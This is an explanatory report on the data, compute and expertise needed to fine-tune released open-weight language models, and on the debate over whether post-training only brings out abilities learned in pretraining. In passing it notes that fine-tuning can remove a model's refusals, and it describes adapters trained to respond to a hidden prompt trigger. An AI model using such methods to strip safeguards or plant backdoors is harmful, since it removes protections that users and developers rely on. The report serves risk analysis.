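# Data, compute and skill needed to change released AI models

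## What can be changed in a released model and how the cost is counted

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. During training, an algorithm measures how far off each prediction was and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After trillions of tokens, the file of weights holds everything the model has learned.

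Some developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, calls a model "open-weight" if anyone can freely download its weights; "released model" means the same thing here. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that most open models come without their training code or data, so people who want to change one know only roughly how it was made.

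A released model's style, persona, values, knowledge of a field and reasoning skill are all stored in the same file, and further training can in principle change any of them. Researchers disagree about whether this training only brings out what the model had already learned or adds new abilities that take increasing resources to gain. They also disagree about whether the resource that matters is compute, or people and data.

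Further training doesn't use the developer's servers, so the developer can't block it. The modifier copies the model file to their own machine or a rented one and runs ordinary training software on it. The developer can ask hosting sites to stop new downloads but, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes, cannot revoke the copies people already hold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release, an attacker could fine-tune the company's open-weight models (train them further on a smaller, chosen set of data) to get past their refusals, and OpenAI could neither add safeguards nor withdraw access.

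Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The developer can inspect the uploaded data, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) observes, and can refuse the job. Developers can do neither when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own. A license may still forbid certain uses, but it is enforced through the courts and doesn't technically prevent anyone from running the training.

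### Base models and post-trained models

Developers build a language model in two phases, and someone modifying it may start from the product of either. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes both phases in unusual detail, since the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI published the data and code along with the weights. The institute pretrained the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code. It then trained the model in two shorter stages of 100 billion tokens each, the first rich in math, code and question answering and the second in long documents. This first phase produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. It may answer a question or follow it with more questions, as in an exam paper.

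Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Ettinger and colleagues used one base to make a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers and another that answers briefly and calls software tools. Some developers don't publish the base model. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen 3 32B only in post-trained form, so anyone who builds on it starts with Alibaba's choices about tone and refusals.

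### The training methods and the data they need

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs example prompts with example answers, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, write out the quantity that training pushes down, for a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

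Each term in the loss is large when the model gave the example's next token a low probability. Training reduces the loss by making the example answer more likely, token by token. Somebody has to write, buy or generate those answers, and the model learns their faults as well as their strengths.

Preference optimization needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the common method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to its starting point. Neither answer has to be very good, because the training signal comes from the difference between them.

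Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without example answers. The modifier supplies prompts and a way to score attempts, such as a program that checks a math result or runs code against tests. The model writes many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ettinger and colleagues used RL for math, code and following precise instructions, and also for general chat, where no simple program can verify an answer.

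Continued pretraining resumes next-word prediction on a large amount of new text, usually from one domain or language. The text can be raw. *SmolLM3*, the announcement of a small model by Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing weights, describes a 100-billion-token stage meant to increase how much text the model could handle at once. Hugging Face calls this mid-training.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic version, in which the student copies the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Many modifiers have only the teacher's written answers, in which case distillation is SFT on examples written by the teacher. Both versions require prompts, access to a teacher and money to run it.

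A low-rank adapter (LoRA) can be combined with any of these methods and needs no special kind of data. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small added set. For a layer whose weights form a table of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers, a rank-16 adapter consists of two thin tables, 5,120 by 16 and 16 by 5,120, whose product the software adds to the original. Training then adjusts about 164,000 numbers instead of 26 million. Even a rank-1 adapter can visibly change a model's behavior. Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 such adapters, each designed to make a model bring up a particular topic only when the prompt began with a secret code.

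### From tokens to GPU-hours

Computing cost starts from a count of arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should measure training under the EU's AI Act, give two ways to reach it. One works from the model and the data:

C = 6 × P × D

Training compute is estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counted again each time training passes over the same text. Wani and colleagues explain that the factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token to run the model forward and about four to work out the corrections.

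The Commission states this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large released models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these P should count only that fraction. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that pretraining took 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one graphics processor running for one hour. Setting P to 37 billion implies that each processor did about 340 trillion operations a second, which is plausible, whereas 671 billion implies about 6,200 trillion, well beyond what the chip can do.

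The Commission's other formula works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L the seconds they run, H the peak speed of each in operations per second, and U the utilization, or the share of that peak the job achieves. Utilization is below 100% partly because processors spend some of their time waiting for data. Ettinger and colleagues reached 41% with their 32-billion-parameter model, and Wani and colleagues cite 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1. Setting the formulas equal and solving for N × L gives processor-seconds, which can be divided by 3,600 to get GPU-hours.

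Suppose a modifier trains a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems, each 5,000 tokens long, and goes through the set five times, much the recipe behind s1, a reasoning model from 2025. Then:

D = 1,000 × 5,000 × 5 = 25 million tokens

C = 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (25 × 10^6) = 4.8 × 10^18 operations

Most published figures are given in terms of Nvidia's H100 processor, which peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. At 40% utilization it performs about 396 trillion, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on 25 million tokens takes one H100 about 12,100 seconds, or 3.4 hours. This is close to measured speeds. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model at 1,960 tokens per second on each H100, and at that rate 25 million tokens take 3.5 hours.

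EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an hourly rate of $2.74 from an index of completed rentals in mid-October 2026, and a median of $3.53 among advertised rates. The run costs about $9 at the lower rate and $12 at the higher. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide on a GPU marketplace's own site, gives a range of roughly $2 to $12 an hour for on-demand rental, so the same run could cost about $40 at the top of that range.

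Hourly rates also change with the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* records one-year H100 contracts rising from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. GPU-hours are therefore safer than dollars for comparing figures from different years. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses formulas to estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million, but it estimates the cost at $2.9 million against a reported $5.6 million. Most of the cost gap comes from the hourly rate, which is about $1.16 in the estimate and $2 in DeepSeek's own figures.

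In practice, the 3.4-hour job would need more than one H100. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and full training of a 32-billion-parameter model with the standard optimizer takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or about 500 gigabytes. The modifier would spread the work over eight or more processors for under half an hour, with slightly lower utilization because the processors have to exchange data. Training an adapter instead takes far less memory, but it saves much less arithmetic because every token still has to pass through the whole model.

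Training compute, and therefore cost, rises in proportion to the number of tokens. Continued pretraining of the same model on 100 billion tokens takes 4,000 times the compute of a 25-million-token run, or about 13,500 GPU-hours, which cost $37,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model also has to generate its attempts, which adds roughly two operations per parameter for every token generated, usually at poor hardware utilization.

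Distillation likewise adds the teacher's running time, which Wani and colleagues count as 2 × P × D with the teacher's parameters. In their example, an 8-billion-parameter student learns from DeepSeek-R1, a 685-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 800,000 samples. They calculate a total of 622 H100-hours and call this over 2,000 times more efficient than training the student's ordinary counterpart. They assumed 750 tokens per sample, which is low for written-out reasoning and so makes the total too small. They also counted all of the teacher's parameters, which makes the total too large, because DeepSeek-R1 shares the mixture-of-experts design of DeepSeek-V3. With 37 billion active parameters, the total drops to about 54 hours. The comparison is also odd because the student started as a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had already pretrained, so the 622 hours were in addition to the 1.26 million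 GPU-hours that Wani and colleagues themselves estimate for that pretraining.

### Run cost and program cost

The $9 above is a run cost, which is the computing bill for the final training run, assuming the run works. It excludes failed runs, the cost of collecting the thousand solutions, tests of the result, and the salary of the person who knew which settings to try. The program cost includes all of these.

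In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues report both the cost of the final training run and the total development cost for one model. Thomson Reuters took Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters at a time, and trained it further with an emphasis on legal, tax and journalistic work. The final run took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in GPU time by their estimate. They put total development at about $40 million, including staff, computing, pay for domain experts and vendor partnerships. The total is almost 90 times the cost of the final run, but most of it went into research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse, so a second model should cost far less.

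Many published figures fall between a run cost and a program cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a figure of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each. The developers say this excludes earlier research and trial runs. Post-training accounts for 5,000 of those hours, or 0.2%. Ettinger and colleagues distrust single dollar figures and instead report elapsed time of about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which would come to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Their count includes crashes, evaluation and repeated runs, but not salaries or the work of developing the recipe on smaller models. Post-training took roughly 9 of the 56 days, or 16%.

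The difference between DeepSeek's 0.2% and Olmo 3's 16% for post-training is probably partly real, since the Olmo 3 reasoning model went through days of RL. Some of it also comes from how compute is counted. For the SFT stage alone, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each step) in parallel, on 256 GPUs each, for 36 hours. That took about 36,900 GPU-hours, but counting only one successful run would give 9,200. For the pretraining of SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters, Hugging Face counted 276,480 GPU-hours for the main run and another 161,280 for trial runs and debugging.

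Thomson's $450,000 and Olmo 3's $2.75 million are a poor guide to which job was harder because they cover different things. Thomson's figure covers one successful run that started from another developer's model, while Olmo 3's covers two months of cluster time to train a model from scratch.

Even a clean figure for the cost of a run is useful only alongside the property that changed and the performance the model reached. The Thomson program moved Qwen3.5-397B from 51.5 to 97.3 on a test of political neutrality and from 73.3 to 78.4 on the average of its legal tests, while coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9, so there is no single "cost of changing the model" in that case. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* makes a similar distinction for misuse, noting that removing an added filter from a released model is easier than training in a dangerous skill, which takes a curated dataset, computing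 power and expertise. The $9 run covers five passes over a thousand solutions, but the modifier has to pay separately to find out whether the model then solves harder problems or only writes longer answers.

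## The view that fine-tuning brings out abilities already learned in pretraining

Pretraining usually takes more computing than any other stage of making a model, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the results without having to repeat it. If those weights already hold the abilities a modifier wants, further training only has to bring them out, which could take very little compute. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, gave this view its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. They wrote that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", whereas alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write in many styles, and post-training gets it to use that of a helpful assistant.

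The hypothesis makes a prediction that is easy to test. If post-training mostly teaches style, then a small set of examples should be enough.

### What a thousand examples can do

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts with answers. They wanted the prompts to vary as much as possible and the answers to share one style. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400. The team sampled across its subjects, picked the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10. They then dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. Another 200 came from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 were hand-picked from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks and wrote the last 200 answers themselves, usually acknowledging the question before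 answering it. The set included 13 harmful or toxic prompts, with answers that fully or partly refused and explained why.

They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on this set, using only SFT. The examples totaled about 750,000 tokens, and training went through them 15 times. By the 6PD formula, that is 4.4 × 10^18 operations, or about three hours on one H100 at 40% utilization. At $2.74 an hour, the run would cost around $8.

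Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, then the leading model, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time.

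Those four systems had different base models from LIMA, so it is hard to attribute the result to the thousand examples. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative because Zhou and colleagues built Alpaca 65B from the same LLaMA base as LIMA, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The workers tended to prefer LIMA.

The test somewhat favored LIMA, because the researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. One group wrote training prompts and another wrote test prompts, but the researchers acknowledge "significant contact between the groups" beforehand. They also graded a sample of 50 answers themselves and rated half of them excellent and 12% failures. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, they rated 45% of the answers excellent and 20% failures. The drop is modest, but 20 prompts are too few to establish much.

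*LIMA* also reports experiments on which features of the data mattered, using a smaller LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 6. Models trained on 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange examples scored half a point lower than those trained on 2,000 examples filtered for quality. Training on varied Stack Exchange questions also worked better than training on the same number of wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no difference. But ChatGPT's helpfulness grades could easily miss gains in accuracy, so the plateau may not extend to harder skills.

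LIMA's thousand training examples were all single exchanges, and in live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues added 30 longer dialogues and trained again from the base model. Failures fell to 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They found this result the most telling. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model to hold a conversation, so they concluded that the ability came from pretraining and "can be invoked through limited supervision".

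Although the run was cheap, Zhou and colleagues describe the mental effort of constructing the LIMA examples as significant and hard to scale up. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, found that much of this effort was unnecessary. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples that had the longest answers. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model won 46.3% of comparisons against one trained on the LIMA examples and lost 28.3%. Against a model trained on the whole Alpaca set, it won 72.4% and lost 15.2%.

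AI judges tend to favor long answers, which alone could explain this result. But the two models trained on 1,000 examples wrote answers of similar length, averaging 225 tokens for the model trained on the longest examples and 212 for the one trained on LIMA's. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues also made baselines that wrote shorter answers respond at similar length, and both AI judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples.

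The advantage over LIMA's examples didn't hold everywhere. With Llama-2-13B as the base, the model trained on the longest answers lost 44.3% of comparisons and won 36.2%. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the answers for style and detail, it won 58.8%. GPT-3.5 had also rated most of the long Alpaca answers only 3.5 out of 5 for quality, so excellent, hand-picked examples were apparently not essential to LIMA's success. With both sets, a thousand examples were enough to make a base model respond in the manner of an assistant, as the hypothesis predicts.

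### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

A small training set is only indirect evidence, because a thousand examples could still change a great deal inside a model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked at what post-training had changed. They asked a tuned model, Llama-2-7B-chat, a question and recorded its answer. For each token in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the preceding tokens, then checked how highly it ranked that token.

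Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about dogs, the base model's first choices included the word "Chihuahua" and facts about the breed's weight and length. Lin and colleagues found similarly few such tokens in two other pairs of base and tuned models. The models in a pair differed most in the first few tokens of an answer and progressively less after that.

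The method counts all tokens equally, but some affect the answer far more than others. The base model predicted each token from the tuned model's preceding words, so it never had to set the direction of the answer. When a tuned model opens its reply to a dangerous request with "sorry", that token largely determines the rest of the reply. The high agreement shows that a base model can continue an assistant's answer, but it may never start one on its own.

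If the base model already has the abilities that fine-tuning brings out, a prompt might be enough to elicit them. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL, and left the weights unchanged. It consists of general instructions and three fixed examples, 1,011 tokens in all. The example answers restate the question in a friendly way, give a detailed list where one is useful and close with a short summary. In one example, the user asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer expresses sympathy, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better to do.

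GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Bare template | URIAL, three examples | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples seems to account for much of URIAL's effect. Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 when its prompt contained ordinary examples with plain answers, although that prompt also lacked URIAL's general instructions. On safety, URIAL raised the same model's score from 1.57 to 4.29, and a version with eight examples raised it to 4.97.

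URIAL did less well in later tests. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared more base models with their official tuned versions on MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations. On the first turn URIAL was competitive, but it matched the tuned version only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did significantly worse on the second turn, perhaps because its examples contain no follow-up questions. Lin and colleagues had also cautioned that coding, math and work as an agent might still require training. The evidence from prompting is therefore strongest for tone and format in short exchanges.

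### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Researchers have struggled to settle the argument partly because the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". They can cite the few examples LIMA needed, the few weights in a LoRA adapter, or a prompt like URIAL, but it isn't obvious that these all show the same thing. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring all three kinds of evidence as the length of a computer program.

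They define a task T by its possible inputs, its possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a function that scores each output. For grade-school math, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A program's score is its average over problems drawn from the distribution. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is then the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

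C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

This program has to be self-contained, so one that solves 90% of word problems would need to include everything it takes to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. The second definition lets the program use a model's weights, written θ, without counting them toward its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The first quantity minus the second is the information that the model contains about the task. A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that some program of at most b bits gets it to score δ. The superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex without the model, but the model is (b, δ)-adaptable to them for a small b and a high δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff for "small" or "high", so they plot how the achievable score rises with program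 length.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, just as nobody can compute the shortest possible compression of a file. But any program that works gives an upper bound, so the team wrote many programs and kept those that none of the shorter ones matched. A program's length includes its Python script and any data it loads, but not standard software libraries.

A prompt can be written as a program that stores the prompt in compressed form, decompresses it and places it before each test question. The compression uses the model's own predictions. A token to which the model assigns probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, so text the model predicts well takes very few bits.

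Training data can be turned into a program in much the same way. The script unpacks each batch of examples in turn, trains the model on it, and then answers the test questions once training is done. The number of bits needed to store an example is its SFT loss from the previous section, summed over the whole text and calculated with base-2 logarithms. A program of a given length can therefore hold more examples if the model already predicts them well.

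For an adapter, the program stores the trained numbers directly, normally at 16 bits each. A rank-16 adapter for one layer of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers would take 2.6 million bits. One variant shortens the program by learning how many numbers each layer needs and how precisely to store them. In the experiments, prompts scored best among the shortest programs, small training sets among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

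### How short the programs are

Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran this on SmolLM3 and on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, mostly starting from the checkpoint at the end of the first pretraining stage. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems. IFEval tests whether a model follows rules that software can check, such as writing only in lowercase. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

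| Starting model | Task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | English to French | 3,992 | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 5 million | 67.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 25 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 50 billion | 58.4% |

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the math problems, so the 4,358-bit program raised the largest model's accuracy by at least 42 points. The program is 545 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. The script for a prompting program, which isn't about math, takes 3,704 bits by itself, so if this program was a prompt, as the shortest ones generally were, its actual content took about 650 bits. Some of the gain probably comes from getting the model to state its answer where the grader looks for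 it, which is the kind of change the hypothesis is about.

The bound of fifty billion bits in the last row of the table is probably very loose, so it is weak evidence against this view. Fifty billion bits is about the space needed to store all three billion weights of SmolLM3, so the program was in effect a complete replacement model. The entire math training set compresses to about 30 million bits, and a program that contained this data and repeated the training could in principle produce the same weights with less than a thousandth of the length.

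The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needs the 5 million bits in the table to reach its best math score, but for the post-trained version, increasing program length beyond 10,000 bits hardly changes the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that pretraining makes good performance reachable and post-training makes it easy to reach. Olmo 3's developer used about 45 billion tokens of data for post-training, and someone who downloads the finished model can reach good performance with a short program without repeating that work.

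Part of this collapse has a simpler explanation, which is that the post-training data of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two further tasks to separate the effects. Some of the effect attributed to post-training may also come from earlier training, because both models went through additional stages between the first part of pretraining and post-training, and one of Olmo 3's was rich in math. Peak scores also rose, with SmolLM3 going from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K, which is hard to describe purely as easier access to abilities the model already had.

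Post-training can also make information harder for a model to use. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined what models represent about a text and what they can use when they answer, and it links post-training to a decline in what they can use. In Gemma 3 and the reasoning version of Olmo 3, less of the information was available at the point where the model gives its answer. The paper concludes that the hypothesis holds for how models represent the text but not for the model as a whole. In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery had found the opposite effect, that post-training created a model's ability to recognize its own writing.

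### What program length leaves out

The tasks are easy by the standards of 2026. A model with 3 billion parameters scores above 80% on GSM8K after ordinary post-training, and short programs for grade-school arithmetic are weak evidence about research mathematics or long software projects. The program lengths are also only upper bounds, and the complexity of a task without any model is even harder to estimate. A program could include the whole model, which would take about 5 × 10^11 bits for Olmo 3 32B, but a much shorter solution might exist. The team can therefore set an upper limit on how much information must be added to a model for a task, but can't measure how much the model already contains.

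A short program may also take a lot of data and compute to find, because its length doesn't reflect the search for it. The team trained the adapters on the full set of 395,000 math examples, even when the result fitted into a file the size of a photograph. For IFEval, they had a post-trained Olmo 3 model write candidate answers and kept the correct ones. A modifier would need the data, the teacher model and enough compute for failed attempts before having a 151-kilobyte file to share. Anyone with the same weights could then use that file with almost no further data or compute.

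Critics object that if the ability were already there, a few examples should bring out all of it. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, by Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, instead found that scores keep rising with more data along a power law. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is why their definition includes δ, since a model may need only a short program to reach 72% but a long one to reach its limit. The reply is fair, but it weakens the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues claimed that almost all capability comes from pretraining, while the 2026 version is only that a short program can bring out a good deal of it.

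### Telling a hidden ability from a missing one

For a modifier, it matters a great deal whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability or merely doesn't show it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two can look identical before training. They propose a measure that draws on the course of training. Before the model trains on each example, one records how many bits it would need to encode the correct answer. The excess description length (EDL) is the sum of those bits over n examples, minus what the final model would need for n fresh ones:

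EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the final model's average loss on unseen examples.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 yes-or-no questions and starts by guessing, so each answer takes one bit to encode. If it learns the pattern after five examples and then needs only 0.1 bits per answer, the EDL is 5 × (1 − 0.1) = 4.5 bits. If it needs 80 examples to learn the pattern, the EDL is 72 bits. If the answers are random, there is no pattern to learn, so each answer still takes one bit at the end and the EDL is about zero. EDL therefore excludes memorization and counts only learning that carries over to new questions.

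*Bits That Count* applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning, across several model families. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough to reach a large part of the model's maximum performance. Controlled experiments that varied what the models had learned beforehand supported the explanation.

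Work on adapters also supports this view. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, which is in the same range as the short programs for math and translation, although the two methods have little in common.

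These findings make it hard for a developer to judge a model before release. A poor score on a dangerous task may mean that the model can't do it, or that nobody has yet supplied the right few hundred bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest asking instead how much shorter the weights make the shortest program for the dangerous task. If the difference is very small, publishing the weights adds little risk. Donoway and colleagues expect that people with limited resources could bring out a hidden ability with very little data and computing, but would face a higher and more predictable barrier if they had to teach the model the ability.

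## The view that fine-tuning teaches new ability at a rising price

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis accept that a few examples can change how a model answers, but argue that accuracy keeps improving long after the model has learned the format, with each further gain taking more data than the last. If they are right, someone who modifies a released model can change its style for a few dollars but has to keep spending to give it a new ability.

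### Scores that keep rising with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues tested this in 2024 on base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained all the weights for three passes on sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, skipping the larger sizes where a dataset had too few examples. The tasks were grade-school math (GSM8K), questions that require chaining two facts together, coding, and following instructions. For instruction following, they tried both Conifer, whose prompts contain many detailed constraints like those in the test, and Dolly, whose prompts are ordinary requests.

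Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D along a curve of this form:

P = a × D^(1/b)

The exponent 1/b describes how steeply accuracy climbs. The table gives it for the smaller models, calculated from the fitted values of b.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Two-step questions | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Coding | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
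| Instructions (Conifer) | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by 1.35 when the exponent is 0.13 and by 1.10 when it is 0.04. For Llama-3-8B on math, the fitted curve rises from 36% at 100 examples to 48% at 1,000 (the measured score was 46.5%) and 62% at 7,500, the full dataset. The curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, so it can only describe the early gains. Each curve is fitted to at most six dataset sizes, and another slowly rising curve might fit just as well.

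Researchers more often write such laws for error, which can keep shrinking without falling below zero. If error falls as n^(−0.1), where n is the number of examples, ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, cutting it by about a fifth. Halving the error takes 2^10, or roughly a thousand, times as much data. A modifier whose model gets 40% of answers wrong after 1,000 examples would need 10,000 to reach 32%, 100,000 to reach 25% and a million to reach 20%. Computing costs rise in proportion, so a $9 run on a thousand worked solutions becomes a $9,000 run on a million, and the modifier also has to find another 999,000 solutions.

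A better base model can need much less data. According to the curves for the two Llama-3 sizes, the 70-billion-parameter model reaches 53% on math with 100 examples, while the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 2,500. Training the larger model takes nearly nine times as much compute per token, but the whole run would still take only about a third as much as the smaller model's.

To see what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort Llama-3 models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors leveled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full dataset. The team also found that Llama-3-8B solved 14.7% of the math test after training on LIMA's thousand examples and 46.5% after training on a thousand math problems. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two versions' answers using the prompt from LIMA's evaluation, it rated the LIMA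 version better 84.4% of the time and the math version better 0.24%. Its ratings did agree with accuracy on the two-step questions, so this kind of judging is unreliable rather than consistently wrong.

Rising scores alone don't prove that a model has learned something new, because more examples might only make an existing skill more reliable, and base models can already do some grade-school math. A smaller experiment on recent news is harder to explain this way. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends. They trained models on a direct question about each event, then asked a question that took one more step, such as who the father of 2023's most streamed artist is. The base model went from 12% to 37% on these second questions, and a model that had first been trained on older two-step questions went from 27% to 55%. The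 facts can't have come from pretraining, so fine-tuning must have added them, although many of both models' wrong answers still included invented details about the events.

### Ratings that stop rising while accuracy stays flat

Human judges can make the same mistake as the AI model that judged the math comparison. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts. They rated around 70% of the best imitation's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, and their ratings soon stopped improving as the training set grew.

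Style transferred very well. On prompts where ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model did so 13% of the time, rising to 50% after 20 million tokens of training and 81% after 150 million. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts a second time, it used a list again 83% of the time. But on tests of general knowledge, coding and factual questions, the models trained on broad conversations did no better than their base models and sometimes worse. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

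| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

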